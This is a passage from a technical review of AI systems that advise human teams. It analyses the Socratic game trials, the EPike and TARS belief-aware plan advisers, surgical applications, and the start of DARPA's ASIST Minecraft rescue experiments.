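To test the model, Seo and colleagues gave it a sub-task as its intent, let it play 1,000 times, and counted how often it completed that sub-task within 20 steps. They labelled a failure "wrong" if the model completed a different sub-task and "nowhere" if it completed none.

| Game | Intent | Success | Nowhere | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movers | Truck | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
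| | Box 1 | 75.4% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| | Box 2 | 72.5% | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| | Box 3 | 69.3% | 16.9% | 13.8% |
| | Average | 79.2% | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| Flood | City Hall | 88.3% | 11.4% | 0.3% |
| | Bridge 1 | 59.4% | 38.4% | 2.2% |
| | Bridge 2 | 45.4% | 51.5% | 3.1% |
| | Campsite | 38.2% | 52.6% | 9.2% |
| | Average | 57.8% | 38.5% | 3.7% |

The truck was easy because a player carrying a box is almost always on the way there, while a player with empty hands could be heading for any of the boxes. Seo and colleagues also attribute the uneven results to differences between the recorded players. They find it encouraging that most failures are "nowhere" failures, since the model seldom goes somewhere it wasn't told to go.

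That is somewhat reassuring, but the "nowhere" failures also matter, because Socratic values each combination of intents by following the learned model to the end of the game. More than half of the model's trips to the campsite achieved nothing in 20 steps, two thirds of a game. If real players are better at getting there, Socratic will undervalue every plan that includes the campsite and may send people elsewhere when they should go there.

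The test also starts from a known intent, so it can't show how well Socratic recognizes the intents of real players. The nearest evidence is from Seo and Unhelkar's tests with artificial players, in which BTIL was much worse at identifying intents in Flood than in Movers.

### How the advice reaches the player

Above the game, the player sees an icon of an AI coach with a speech balloon, which normally reads "Keep up the good work." When Socratic's estimates trigger an intervention, the game stops. The balloon then shows a message that the teamwork could be improved, along with a recommended step, and a red circle marks the place on the map. The player must click "Confirm" to resume the game, but the click only acknowledges the message, and the player doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

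Seo and colleagues kept TIC's penalty for each message, which is one time step in Movers and zero in Flood. They chose the threshold δ for each task by trying many values in simulated games. In Movers, δ is 5, so Socratic interrupts only when the estimated benefit of its advice is more than about six time steps. In Flood, δ is 0.1, so an estimated benefit of a tenth of a person rescued is enough.

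The paper argues that a short delay is justified if it helps a rescue. But a delay can also lead to deaths, and the game doesn't show this because the flood stops while the player reads. If each message in Flood took one step, the 2.3 messages that players received on average would use nearly 8% of the 30 steps.

### The randomised trial

For the second study, Seo and colleagues recruited players through Prolific, a website where people sign up for online research. Of the 73 who opened the study, 61 finished it. For both Movers and Flood, everyone had a tutorial and one practice game without advice, then played three test games. In the test games, one group received advice from Socratic and the other received none. The analysis covers the first 30 players in each group, and the scores for Movers already include the penalty of one step per message.

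| | With Socratic | Without advice | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in Movers (± standard deviation) | 90.8 ± 8.4 | 78.6 ± 21.7 | < 0.001 |
| Score in Flood | 6.1 ± 1.5 | 5.3 ± 1.7 | < 0.01 |
| Messages in Movers | 3.9 ± 1.7 | | |
| Messages in Flood | 2.3 ± 2.1 | | |

If the message counts are averages per game, as they appear to be, advised teams finished Movers at about step 55 and unadvised teams at about step 71. The spread of scores also shrank by more than half. This suggests that advice helped mainly by preventing very bad games, in which the player and the robot kept waiting at different boxes.

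The unadvised players did better than one might expect from TIC's simulations, where a typical run of Movers with two artificial players took about 95 steps. If the two versions of the game are comparable, people notice a mismatch sooner than the artificial players did, which leaves less for an adviser to improve.

In Flood, advised teams rescued an average of 0.8 more people per game than unadvised teams, which averaged 5.3. A team that never reaches the mall can rescue at most three people, so unadvised teams must have reached it in at least 57% of their games, and advised teams in at least 77%.

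The published p-values are probably too low. Seo and colleagues do not name the test they used. Each group had 30 people, who each played three test games of each kind, or 90 in total. A t-test, the usual test for a difference between two averages, gives p-values of about 0.007 for Movers and 0.06 for Flood if each group has 30 independent scores. With 90 scores, it gives about 0.001 for Flood and far less for Movers, which is consistent with the published values. But three games by the same person are not independent, because a good player is likely to do well in all of them, so the correct values probably lie in between. The difference in Movers would very likely remain significant under a stricter test, but the difference in Flood is less certain.

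### What the players thought of it

Afterwards, the advised players rated six statements about the coach from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The average was 3.81 for Movers (standard deviation 1.03) and 3.28 for Flood (standard deviation 1.32), and 78% of answers were favourable in Movers and 58% in Flood. One of the six statements was that the player had generally followed the suggestions, which describes the player rather than the coach, so the averages are not purely ratings of the coach. Responses to that statement are also the only evidence about compliance that Seo and colleagues report. They assumed the compliance figure of 0.9 before the trial, and the game records could presumably have supplied a measured one.

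The statement that suggestions in Flood were timely was the only one that did not get more positive than negative answers. One player complained of wasting a few moves because a suggestion came late. The method always involves some delay because the filter needs a few moves of evidence. In a 30-step game, three wasted moves are a tenth of the available time. Seo and colleagues conclude that players may want more help with planning, and a plan at the start would have avoided this problem.

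Both groups also rated three statements about the robot and the team, and their answers hardly differed. Seo and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparison was fair, since both groups had the same impression of the robot. It could equally be disappointing, because one statement was that the team worked fluently together, which an adviser is supposed to bring about. Advised players rated that statement 3.43 on average in Movers and 3.27 in Flood, compared with 3.23 and 3.30 for unadvised players. Socratic raised the teams' scores without making the teamwork feel noticeably smoother, although a group of 30 is too small to rule out a modest improvement.

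### One person and a robot

Neither of Socratic's studies had two people working together, although the paper's subtitle refers to enhancing "human teamwork". Each participant's partner was a robot that followed a known program and couldn't misread a message, resent one or get tired. With a second person, Socratic would have had to learn another set of habits, and either person might have ignored its advice. The designers also decided how readily the robot would give up on an empty meeting place, as in TIC's simulations.

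Seo and colleagues do not say whether the robot also followed the advice. If it did, half of every team complied perfectly, and part of the gain came from directing the robot. If it didn't, only the player could adapt, and the most useful thing to tell the player was where the robot was going.

### Better information or a better model?

The two groups differed in more than the learned team model. Socratic has access to the whole map, while the player sees only part of it, so every recommendation also gave the player information they lacked. A recommendation to go to box 2, for example, is a strong hint that the robot is there or will be soon. The advised players also had to stop and think several times per game. Because the control group had no adviser, the trial cannot separate these effects from the contribution of the team model.

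Further comparison groups could separate them.

| Comparison group | What the players would get | What it would mean if Socratic's players still did better |
|---|---|---|
| Full view | the whole map, including the robot, throughout the game | advice helps even people who can see everything |
| Location report | the robot's position, at the moments when Socratic would have sent a message | the recommendation adds something to the information |
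| Pause only | a pause at those moments and a prompt to rethink the plan | the gain is not just from stopping to think |
| Simple rule | recommendations from an adviser that sees the whole map but has no learned model | the learned model is useful in itself |

The simple rule is the most important of these. In Movers, an adviser using such a rule could wait until nobody was carrying a box and then send both players to the box closest to them both. It would need no recordings, intent labels or filter, and it would send three messages per game, one for each box, while Socratic sent 3.9. If both players followed the advice, they would never wait at different boxes, so the rule might well match or beat Socratic. With a robot that ignores advice, the adviser could name the box that the robot was approaching. Flood would be a fairer test of the learned model, because a good rule for Flood would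 have to specify when to split the team up.

TIC's simulations don't settle the matter either. They compared the value-based strategy with an expert's list of acceptable combinations, but both relied on the learned model to infer what the players were doing. The poor results for the campsite may mean that Socratic tolerates errors in its model, as TIC did in simulation, or that the advice worked for reasons that had little to do with the model.

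A trial with these groups would need many more players, because the difference between two advisers is probably smaller than the difference between having an adviser and having none. If the learned model accounts for half of the gain in Flood, that is 0.4 of a person. If scores varied as much as they did in this trial, a study would need about 250 independent games per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

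If the only goal is higher scores, the source of the gain matters only because it affects how much work is needed to achieve it. Forty people had to report and check their intents so that Socratic could learn two small games, and doing the same for an operating team would be a much larger job. If most of the benefit comes from telling people what they cannot see, a screen showing everyone's position would take less work and couldn't recommend the wrong action.

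### The limits that the designers give

Seo and colleagues call Socratic a proof of concept. They propose future work on larger teams, changing environments, several objectives, newly formed teams and members with different expertise. They also want to vary the recommendations and deliver them by voice or augmented reality. Because an AI coach can be wrong, they want research on how people come to trust one to the right degree.

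Seo and colleagues also simplified the team model by including only each person's intent, not what the person believes about the parts of the map they cannot see. They write that the experiments confirm this choice for these two games. The trial does show that an adviser can help without modeling beliefs, but it did not compare that adviser with one that models them. A player who drives to bridge 1 because the fire engine was there a moment ago needs a different message from one who guessed.

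### From games to operating rooms

Socratic's designers have not yet published another trial of an adviser with people. None appears among the papers that NSF, the US agency that funded the work, listed under its grant as of January 2026. The closest follow-up is a short paper from May 2025, *AI-Assisted Coordination of Human Teams in Situated Tasks* (Seo, Qian and Unhelkar, 2025), which outlines the questions about people and about AI that researchers would have to answer before "AI Coaches and Coordinators" could work in practice.

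Surgery is still the main practical aim. *An AI Coach for Surgical Teamwork*, a project page from the group at Rice, describes an "envisioned" adviser for heart operations that would learn from recordings of staff behavior and from physiological data. Getting such data is a large part of the work. Socratic could read the position of every box and vehicle directly from the game, but an operating room provides no such record. A partner group, the MRCAS Lab at Harvard Medical School and VA Boston, has its own project page, *An AI Coach for Enhancing Teamwork in the Cardiac Operating Room*. The publications listed there mostly address this measurement problem, for example by estimating mental workload or judging teamwork from video and voices. In 2025 the lab also presented an evaluation of a system for managing interruptions in a simulated heart operating room, a related but narrower problem.

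The follow-up study closest to Socratic's purpose analyses speech instead of movements. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models to Detect Team Mental Model Misalignments*, Dias, Unhelkar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could tell from a conversation that members of a surgical team had misunderstood one another. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 24 conversations between a surgeon, an anaesthetist and a perfusionist, who runs the heart-lung machine. Half were supposed to contain a misunderstanding. Six clinicians reviewed the scripts, three to each script, and judged five to be very realistic, 15 moderately realistic and four not realistic at all. The researchers dropped those four, along with one for which the clinicians' judgement of whether the team was aligned differed from Claude's.

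Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o then classified all 19 remaining conversations correctly. The test was easy because a language model had written each script to illustrate either a misunderstanding or its absence, and the researchers had removed the one disputed case. Real misunderstandings often go unspoken. In the protamine case, for example, the trainee might say nothing.

Both models did much worse at judging whether a misunderstanding's severity was low, moderate or high. Of the nine conversations that contained a misunderstanding, Claude agreed with the clinicians on three, which is the average expected from guessing, and GPT-4o agreed on five. Dias and colleagues suggest that a future adviser could call for a pause when it detects a serious misunderstanding, which would require it to judge severity well. Both models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may do better. TIC tries to solve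 the same problem with its estimate of regret.

Other researchers are trying to produce advice for surgical teams. *Actionable Real-Time Modeling of Surgical Team Dynamics via Time-Expanded Interaction Graphs* (2026) uses a neural network to predict from a team's interactions whether an operation will run long, then suggests changes in behaviour that would alter the prediction. De Luca (2026), in *From Multimodal Observation to Interpretable Suggestions*, takes a similar approach to a range of teamwork skills. These suggestions concern how people work together rather than where somebody should go next, so they could be useful for training as well as during an operation.

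Both works use simulated procedures to test how well the method predicts performance, but good predictions don't guarantee good advice. For example, operations might tend to be shorter when the surgeon and nurses talk a lot because simple operations leave more time for talking. In that case, telling a team to talk more would not shorten a difficult operation.

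## EPike and TARS: messages that keep a team within a fixed set of plans

TIC and Socratic estimate what each person is trying to do, but not what they think will work. A team can fail because one member knows about a restriction on the task and another doesn't. Brian Williams and his students at MIT have built a series of systems that reason about a team's plans. Pike (2018) is a robot teammate that assumes everyone knows the acceptable plans. EPike (2023) is a teammate that allows for people who don't, and TARS (2024) advises a whole team.

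### Pike and the drink

*Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) describes a robot that helps a woman called Alice make breakfast. Alice takes a mug or a glass, the robot fetches coffee grounds or juice, and Alice then makes her drink, either coffee or juice. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, so only two of the eight possible combinations end with a drink. If Alice takes the mug, Pike discards every combination that includes the glass. The only workable combination left is mug, grounds and coffee, so the robot fetches the grounds. Pike uses the same elimination to infer what Alice intends and to choose what the robot should do.

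Pike also accounts for time. Alice has to leave in seven minutes, which isn't enough time to make coffee and toast a bagel. When she takes the mug, Pike infers that she will have cereal, and the robot fetches milk instead of cream cheese. If Alice's cat knocks the toaster oven off the counter, Pike discards the plans that need it. Pike does most of the calculation before breakfast, when it works out which combinations satisfy every requirement and stores them in a compact form. During the task, it only has to check that at least one is still possible.

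Levine and Williams assume that Alice is rational, meaning that she won't knowingly make conflicting choices. But she might make them unknowingly. Suppose she takes a glass because she wants coffee and doesn't know that coffee can't go in a glass. Pike infers that she wants juice, and the robot fetches juice. The robot gets her intent wrong because it can't represent her mistaken belief about the plan.

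*Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) focuses on this kind of mistake. In its version of the example, the robot fetches the mug or the glass, and the human brews coffee or takes orange juice from the fridge. The robot knows the matching rule, C1, but the human thinks any drink can go in any container. A robot running Pike may fetch the mug at once, since coffee is still possible, and expect the human to see that only coffee is left. But the human still thinks both drinks are acceptable, and if they pick one at random, the task fails half the time.

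### The plan library

EPike, short for Epistemic Pike, starts from a plan library, which specifies all the acceptable ways to do the task. Formally, the library is a tuple (*V*, *E*, *O*, *C*, *Ag*, *f*).

| Symbol | Meaning | In the drink example |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | decision variables, each with a list of options | container: mug or glass; drink: coffee or juice |
| *E* | time points, the moments when someone carries out an action, each with a condition for when it belongs to the plan | picking up the mug, which belongs to the plan only if the container is the mug, and likewise for the other three items |
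| *O* | ordering constraints, which can also have conditions | none, or "the container comes before the drink" |
| *C* | constraints on the variables | C1: mug and coffee, or glass and juice |
| *Ag* | the members of the team | the robot and the human |
| *f* | who carries out each action | the robot fetches containers, the human gets drinks |

Choosing an option for every variable produces a subplan. The drink example has four subplans, and C1 allows two of them. The task succeeds once the team has carried out every action in an allowed subplan, in an allowed order. It fails when no allowed subplan is compatible with what the team has already done.

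Each action is assigned to one partner, but either partner can make decisions for both. For example, the robot can't brew coffee, but it can decide that the drink will be coffee by announcing it. Zhang and Williams call this an equal-partner setting. They use "intent" to mean this kind of choice within the plan, similar to the destination-like intents that TIC infers.

EPike stores the library as a knowledge base, a list of constraints that grows during the task. When the robot picks up the mug, EPike adds that fact to the list. The list then implies that the container is the mug and, by C1, that the drink is coffee. If the human then picks up the juice, the list becomes contradictory, which EPike treats as failure.

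The same method catches actions in the wrong order. Suppose the container has to come first, but the human takes the coffee before the robot has moved. EPike adds to its list that the drink is coffee and that neither "mug, then coffee" nor "glass, then coffee" happened. These entries rule out every container, so the list is contradictory. EPike can therefore detect the error without storing the sequence of events.

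### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

A single knowledge base can describe only one view of the task. EPike uses several, each representing a possible world, and ranks them by how plausible each team member finds them. The drink example needs two worlds, which are identical except that only the first contains C1.

| | World 1 (the real one) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is C1 a rule? | yes | no |
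| What the robot considers possible there | world 1 only | world 2 only |
| What the human considers possible there | both, with world 2 more plausible | both, with world 2 more plausible |

A member believes a statement if it is true in every world that the member finds most plausible. Writing B(robot, …) for "the robot believes that …", the table gives:

- B(robot, C1 is a rule)
- B(human, C1 is not a rule)
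- B(robot, B(human, C1 is not a rule))

The last of these is a nested belief, which we can check by starting in world 1. There, the robot considers only world 1 possible, while the human finds world 2 most plausible. C1 is missing from world 2, so the robot correctly believes that the human doesn't know the rule.

The human believes that the robot doesn't think C1 is a rule either, because in world 2 the robot considers only world 2 possible. This nested belief explains why the human would see no reason to ask about C1.

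Epistemic logic is the study of statements about knowledge and belief. Zhang and Williams adapt a branch of it called conditional doxastic logic, which also represents what people would believe if they learned something new:

B(human, C1 is a rule | the robot believes that C1 is a rule)

The part after the bar is the new information. World 1 is the only world in which the robot believes C1, so a human who learned of the robot's belief would switch to world 1 and accept the rule. This works because the human already considered world 1 possible, though less plausible. The model therefore fixes whether the human will trust an explanation before the task begins.

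Designers could represent a human who distrusts the robot by adding a third world in which C1 is not a rule but the robot wrongly believes it is. If the human finds this world more plausible than world 1, an explanation would only convince the human that the robot is mistaken.

### How messages and actions change the model

EPike can send three kinds of message: explanations, announcements of intent and questions. Each changes the model in a different way.

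If the robot explains C1, the human learns that the robot believes C1 is a rule. Since this is false in world 2, EPike deletes world 2. Only world 1 remains, so both members now know the rule, and each knows that the other knows it. EPike can explain only what it believes, so it can't lie. Its explanations can also state only whether a constraint is in the knowledge base, not what follows from it. For example, the robot can explain that coffee has to go in the mug, and the human can then work out that juice is no longer possible.

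Announcing an intent adds a constraint to every world without deleting any of the worlds. If the robot announces coffee, the drink is coffee in both worlds. In world 1 the container then has to be the mug, while in world 2 either container works. The human still doesn't know the rule but no longer needs to, because the human will get the coffee and the robot will fetch the mug. An announcement could also work with the distrustful human, who might not accept the rule but could accept coffee.

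A question is useful when the robot doesn't know what the human has decided. Suppose the human has already chosen coffee or juice. The model then has one world with coffee in the knowledge base and another with juice. The robot finds them equally plausible, but the human knows which one is real. If the robot asks whether the drink is coffee, it can use the answer to rule out one of the worlds.

Physical actions can also reveal beliefs, because EPike assumes that people do only what they think is feasible. If the human picks up the juice after the robot has fetched the mug, everyone learns that the human thought juice could go in a mug, but the task has already failed. EPike also assumes that everyone sees every action, which is reasonable in a small kitchen but not for two vehicles on different roads.

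### Choosing the next action

After every action or message, EPike updates its model and checks whether the task is over. If the task has failed and the partner may not know, EPike explains the failure. For example, the human may have picked up the juice without knowing that the robot can't reach the glass. If EPike can't determine whether the task has failed, it looks for a question that would settle this. If the task has succeeded and the partner may not know, EPike explains that too. Otherwise, it searches for the best next move, which may be to wait.

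EPike uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the ones that matter most. It searches up to three physical actions ahead. A continuation scores 0 if the task fails and 1 if the task succeeds or is still possible after three actions. When more than one world could be the real one, EPike gives each move its worst-case score across those worlds.

To predict what the human will do, EPike scores each of the human's options twice. The first score uses the worlds that the human finds most plausible, and EPike assumes that the human picks one of the options that score highest there. The second score uses the world that EPike is simulating and determines what the choice is worth. A gap between the two scores lets EPike foresee an honest mistake. For example, if the robot has already fetched the mug, juice scores 1 from the human's point of view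 and 0 in world 1.

EPike also has to allow for either member moving first. It combines their likely actions as follows:

score = (1 − Π *P*ᵢ(wait)) × Σ *E*ᵢ / Σ (1 − *P*ᵢ(wait))

Here *P*ᵢ(wait) is the probability that member *i* waits, and *E*ᵢ is the expected score of that member's next move, with waiting counted as zero. The first factor is the probability that at least one member acts, so the score is 0 if both members are certain to wait for each other.

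By default, EPike multiplies a plan's score by 0.9 for each explanation or question and by 0.85 for each announcement, but it doesn't penalize waiting or physical actions. Designers can change these values. With the defaults, a plan that needs two explanations can score at most 0.81.

In the drink example, these rules give the following scores for the robot's first move.

| First move | What EPike expects to follow | Score if the order is free | Score if the container must come first |
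|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | the human takes a drink and the robot fetches the matching container | 1 | 0 |
| Explain C1 | both members know the rule and choose accordingly | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Announce coffee | the robot fetches the mug and the human gets coffee | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fetch the mug | the human may take juice before the robot can explain | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The last row comes from the formula above. Once the robot has the mug, the human is equally likely to take coffee or juice, which is worth 0.5 on average. The robot's best next move is to explain the rule, which is worth 0.9. Neither will wait, so the score is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.7.

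If any order is allowed, EPike waits silently and lets the human choose. If the container must come first, EPike explains the rule, because the human is waiting too and the team would otherwise make no progress. The misunderstanding is the same in both cases, but only the second needs a message. A system that reported every difference in belief, as the 2021 surgical program did, would send one in both.

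EPike also discourages surprises by giving a score of 0 to any action that would contradict what the partner finds most plausible. Suppose the human thinks the robot can't reach the mug. Fetching it without warning would contradict that belief, so EPike first explains that the robot can reach it. This probably makes the robot easier to work with, but EPike sometimes has to send a message before a harmless action.

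### Tests against Pike

Zhang and Williams compared EPike with their own version of Pike, which is EPike plus the assumption that everyone shares its beliefs. They tested both programs on variations of the breakfast example, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated sequences of actions. Each team consisted of two copies of the same program. In the random tasks, the copies disagreed about up to three constraints. The researchers ran each hand-written case 20 times with each program, without a time limit. They also generated ten random cases for each combination of task size and disagreement, and ran each case twice with each program under different time limits.

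In the random tasks, EPike failed less often than Pike under every time limit. It also succeeded more often when it had enough time to search. Longer time limits helped most in the larger tasks. The hand-written cases showed the same pattern. When EPike didn't succeed, it usually stopped acting rather than making a wrong move.

Zhang and Williams count these stoppages as neither successes nor failures. They give three possible causes: the search runs out of time, EPike finds that none of its actions can save the task (for example, because its partner wouldn't trust an explanation), or it wrongly predicts that its partner will act. They suggest letting EPike take its next-best action after a long wait. In a rescue, stopping may be as bad as making a mistake, so the low failure rate makes EPike look somewhat better than it would be in an emergency.

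The researchers measured speed using 500 simulated continuations per decision. EPike was slower than Pike, but only slightly when the two members had no disagreements. Its run time rose with the size of the task and rose sharply with the number of constraints the members disagreed about.

This is expected given how EPike represents beliefs. It treats each possible combination of rules the human may know as a separate world, and it has to check the constraints in every world at each step of the search. Three uncertain rules can produce up to eight worlds, and ten can produce up to 1,024. EPike is therefore slowest when there is the most uncertainty about what the human knows, which is also when teams need it most.

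The tests show that a robot does better when it allows for false beliefs than when it ignores them, but they omit an obvious alternative, in which a robot running Pike tells its partner all the rules before the task starts. In the drink example, this would take one sentence. A full briefing would be impractical for a task with hundreds of rules, and EPike should have the advantage there because it chooses which rules to mention. Comparing EPike with a briefed Pike team would show how large a task has to be before that advantage matters.

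The partners in these tests were also easier to understand than real people, who forget rules, misunderstand explanations and act on impulse. Each partner updated its beliefs exactly as the logic specifies, and the true situation was always among the possibilities that EPike considered. Apart from the constraints in *C*, the partners agreed about everything in the library, including the order of actions.

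### TARS: from teammate to adviser

TARS, which Zhang developed next, can send messages but can't fetch the mug itself. It is also designed for teams whose members can't see everything the others do, and so can be wrong about what has already happened as well as about the rules. For example, a robot that didn't see the human take the coffee may fetch a glass even though it knows C1.

According to MIT AeroAstro, the idea goes back to a 2018 research cruise around Hawaii, where Zhang saw crew members struggle to coordinate when they had different ideas about which tasks needed doing. TARS can correct what members believe about one another, tell them what to do, or ask them questions. ASIST, a US defence research programme on AI that helps teams, partly funded the work.

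TARS keeps EPike's way of representing beliefs about plans and adds probabilities. Williams's group had already done something similar with Pike in 2019, when Levine's *Risk-bounded coordination of human-robot teams through concurrent intent recognition and adaptation* added a probability distribution over the human's intentions. The resulting robot chose actions that were safe enough, asked questions when the answers would reduce its uncertainty, and warned early of likely failure. TARS instead assigns probabilities to the team's mental state, which includes what members believe about one another.

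Probabilities are useful because EPike's ranking shows which world is more plausible but not by how much. An adviser that prepared for the worst case in every possible world would have to send a message whenever a misunderstanding was possible. With probabilities, it can ignore a misunderstanding that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

### A limit on the risk of failure

Zhang treats the decision to intervene as a chance-constrained partially observable Markov decision process, or CC-POMDP. This resembles the Dec-POMDP used by TIC, except that there is only one decision-maker, the adviser, and a limit on the probability of failure. In its general form, the problem is to find a policy π that minimizes

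E[ Σₜ *c*(*m*ₜ) | *b*₀, π ]

subject to

P(failure | *b*₀, π) ≤ Δ

Here *m*ₜ is the adviser's message at time *t*, which may be no message, and *c* is its cost. The initial belief, *b*₀, gives a probability for each possible state, including the state of the members' minds. Δ is the highest acceptable risk. The adviser therefore tries to minimize the cost of communication while keeping the risk within this limit.

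As the team acts, the adviser updates its probabilities using Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) ∝ P(*o* | *s*′, *m*) × Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *m*) × *b*(*s*)

The sum predicts how the state will change from *s* to *s*′ after message *m*, and the first factor adjusts that prediction using the adviser's latest observation, *o*.

Suppose the robot has fetched the mug and the human is about to get a drink. The adviser considers three possibilities: the human knows C1 and so will take coffee, doesn't know C1 and wants coffee, or doesn't know C1 and wants juice. Suppose also that the probability of the human walking to the fridge before getting the drink is 0.9 if they want juice and 0.1 if they want coffee, since they might be going there for milk.

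| What the adviser considers possible | Initial probability | Probability after the human walks to the fridge | Does the task fail without a message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows C1, wants coffee | 70% | 32% | no |
| doesn't know C1, wants coffee | 15% | 7% | no |
| doesn't know C1, wants juice | 15% | 61% | yes |

At first, the risk of failure without a message is 15%. If the human walks to the fridge, it rises to 61%. Assume that an explanation of C1 prevents the mistake 95% of the time, and that the adviser can send it either now or just after the human's next move. Three of the policies it could follow are:

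| Policy | Risk of failure | Average number of messages |
|---|---|---|
| never send a message | 15% | 0 |
| send one only if the human walks to the fridge | 2.2% | 0.22 |
| send one now | 0.75% | 1 |

The risk for the second policy has two parts. There is a 1.5% chance that the human wants juice but doesn't walk to the fridge first, so the adviser gets no warning. There is a further 0.7% chance that the human wants juice and walks to the fridge, but the explanation doesn't work.

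If Δ is 20%, the adviser can stay within the limit without sending anything. If Δ is 5%, the adviser should wait and see, and if it is 1%, the adviser should send the explanation now. If Δ is 0.5%, none of these policies meets the limit, and the designers have to decide what the adviser should do in that case.

The 5% case shows why it helps to plan ahead. An adviser that considered only the present risk, 15%, would send a message at once. If it also counted its later chances to intervene, which TIC does not do, it could wait, because waiting keeps the total risk at 2.2%.

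Risks also add up over a task. If each of three steps carries an independent 5% risk of failure, the team's chance of failing at least once is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A 10% limit for the whole task would require the adviser to intervene, even though no single step looks dangerous.

TARS and TIC would also respond differently to unlikely dangers. In the drink example, the human most likely knows the rule. TIC's value-based strategy acts only on the most likely case, so it would send nothing at first, however bad the consequences of a mistake. TARS's chance constraint would take the 15% risk into account.

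However, a limit on failure treats all failures alike. TIC's reward counts the people rescued, so TIC scores leaving four people at the mall as worse than leaving two at the campsite. An adviser with only a success condition would need a separate limit for each kind of failure, or a reward alongside the limit, to make this distinction.

### The VirtualHome demonstration

Zhang tested EPike and TARS in numerical experiments and in VirtualHome, a 3D simulation of household activities, and reports that both were effective. MIT AeroAstro describes a 3D demonstration in which EPike controlled a robot that had to fetch the right container for the drink a human had chosen. The robot could be wrong about the human or the task. When it was, TARS consistently sent it messages about what the human intended, so that it fetched the right container.

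The demonstration shows that an adviser can find a misunderstanding between two members and correct it without touching the mug or the glass. But the messages went to the robot, which updates its beliefs as programmed, so the demonstration provides no evidence about whether a person would read such a message in time or believe it. Besides intervening consistently when there is a misunderstanding, TARS is supposed to stay silent when the risk is low, and a test of that would have to include many runs in which nothing was wrong.

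MIT AeroAstro also mentions operating rooms and the team shooter *Valorant* as possible uses. Both would be much harder than the drink. The group says real tasks would require improvements, including less computation and richer descriptions of plans.

### What "fixed plan" means

Pike, EPike and TARS keep a team within a fixed plan, meaning that its designers settle the plan library, the condition for success and the beliefs that members might hold before the task begins. During the task, the system works out which of the listed plans the team is following and which of the listed beliefs each member has. The sequence of actions can still vary, since the human can choose coffee or juice, the robot can adapt, and they can often act in either order.

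This leaves Pike a fair amount of flexibility. When the cat breaks the toaster oven, Pike can switch to cereal because the library contains a plan with cereal. It couldn't suggest making toast under the grill unless somebody had added a plan for it. If no listed plan remains possible, Pike reports that the task will fail.

Each of the three things can be wrong. If the human makes tea, the library has no action for it, so the system has to ignore what it observes or mistake it for another action. If the human is happy to drink juice from a mug, EPike still counts the task as a failure, because C1 defines success. If the human avoids the mug because it seems to belong to somebody else, none of the listed beliefs explains this, and an adviser might respond by explaining C1 to a person who already knows it.

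TARS gives a probability only to the beliefs on its list. If the true explanation isn't on that list, new evidence can only shift probability from one wrong explanation to another. Zhang and Williams avoid this problem in EPike by assuming that the initial model always includes the truth. The MIT group hopes to use machine learning to suggest new beliefs during the task.

Levine and Williams compare Pike with systems that invent new plans as they go. They consider such systems well suited to household robots, where flexibility is valuable, but argue that a plan agreed beforehand is better when a team has to avoid dead ends, respond quickly and behave predictably. Many surgical procedures have these requirements, and hospitals already have written protocols for them.

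Unlike TIC, EPike and TARS need no recordings of the team, but someone has to write down the rules and the likely misunderstandings. In 2018, Levine and Williams knew of no planning program that could produce the kind of plan Pike needs, though a human expert could write such a plan as a control program.

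## ASIST: advisers to three-person human teams in Minecraft

ASIST (Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams), the US defence programme that helped pay for TARS, tested advisers on teams of three people who could talk to one another throughout the task. By contrast, TARS sent its test messages to a programmed robot, and Socratic advised one person at a time. For ASIST, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded several groups over four years to build competing advisers, and others to measure teamwork and run the experiments.

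According to DARPA's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams*, the programme aimed to build AI that could infer what its human partners want and know, predict what they will need, and help accordingly. In 2020, MIT CSAIL's *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* described a hoped-for adviser that could tell a rescuer that a teammate wasn't answering because she had taken off her radio and needed two more minutes with a victim. When the programme ended, Adam Fouse of Aptima, which led development of the test environment, told ASU News (2024) that AI's ability to supply the right information at the right time had proved "a bit limited".

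### The rescue task

The experiments took place in Minecraft, a video game whose world is made of blocks. In the first, people searched a building alone. In the second, they worked in teams of three without an adviser. The third, Study 3, added advisers. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes its 113 teams: 15 had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser, and 84 had one of six AI advisers (14 teams per adviser).

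Each team carried out two 17-minute missions in a partly collapsed building, with the first two minutes of each mission for planning. Only the Medic could diagnose injuries and stabilise victims. The Engineer cleared rubble and could see which rooms were likely to collapse. The Transporter moved fastest and could detect from a distance whether a room contained a victim. Anyone could carry a victim, but a rescue counted only if the Medic had stabilised the victim and somebody had taken them to the evacuation point for their injury. Critical victims also needed a second player to stay close by while the Medic worked, or the treatment failed.

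Each player therefore had information that the others needed. They could share it by voice or by placing marker blocks, which also appeared on a shared map. Each mission also had a planned disruption. New rubble fell during the first, and the shared map went blank during the second.

The advisers sent text messages to one, two or all three players. They could follow every action and see whatever the players could see (the human adviser watched on video), but they didn't know where undiscovered victims were. In this respect ASIST was a harder test than Socratic's trial, in which the adviser could see the whole map but the player couldn't. An ASIST adviser could only combine what the three players had already found, or notice how they were working together.

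### The USC adviser

A group led by the University of Southern California (USC) built ATOMIC, which *Inferring Player and Team Models in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Task* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail. ATOMIC estimates how well the team is working together, which in principle lets it advise a team on a different task with little modification. It has no map of the building and, unlike TIC, does not estimate where each person is heading.

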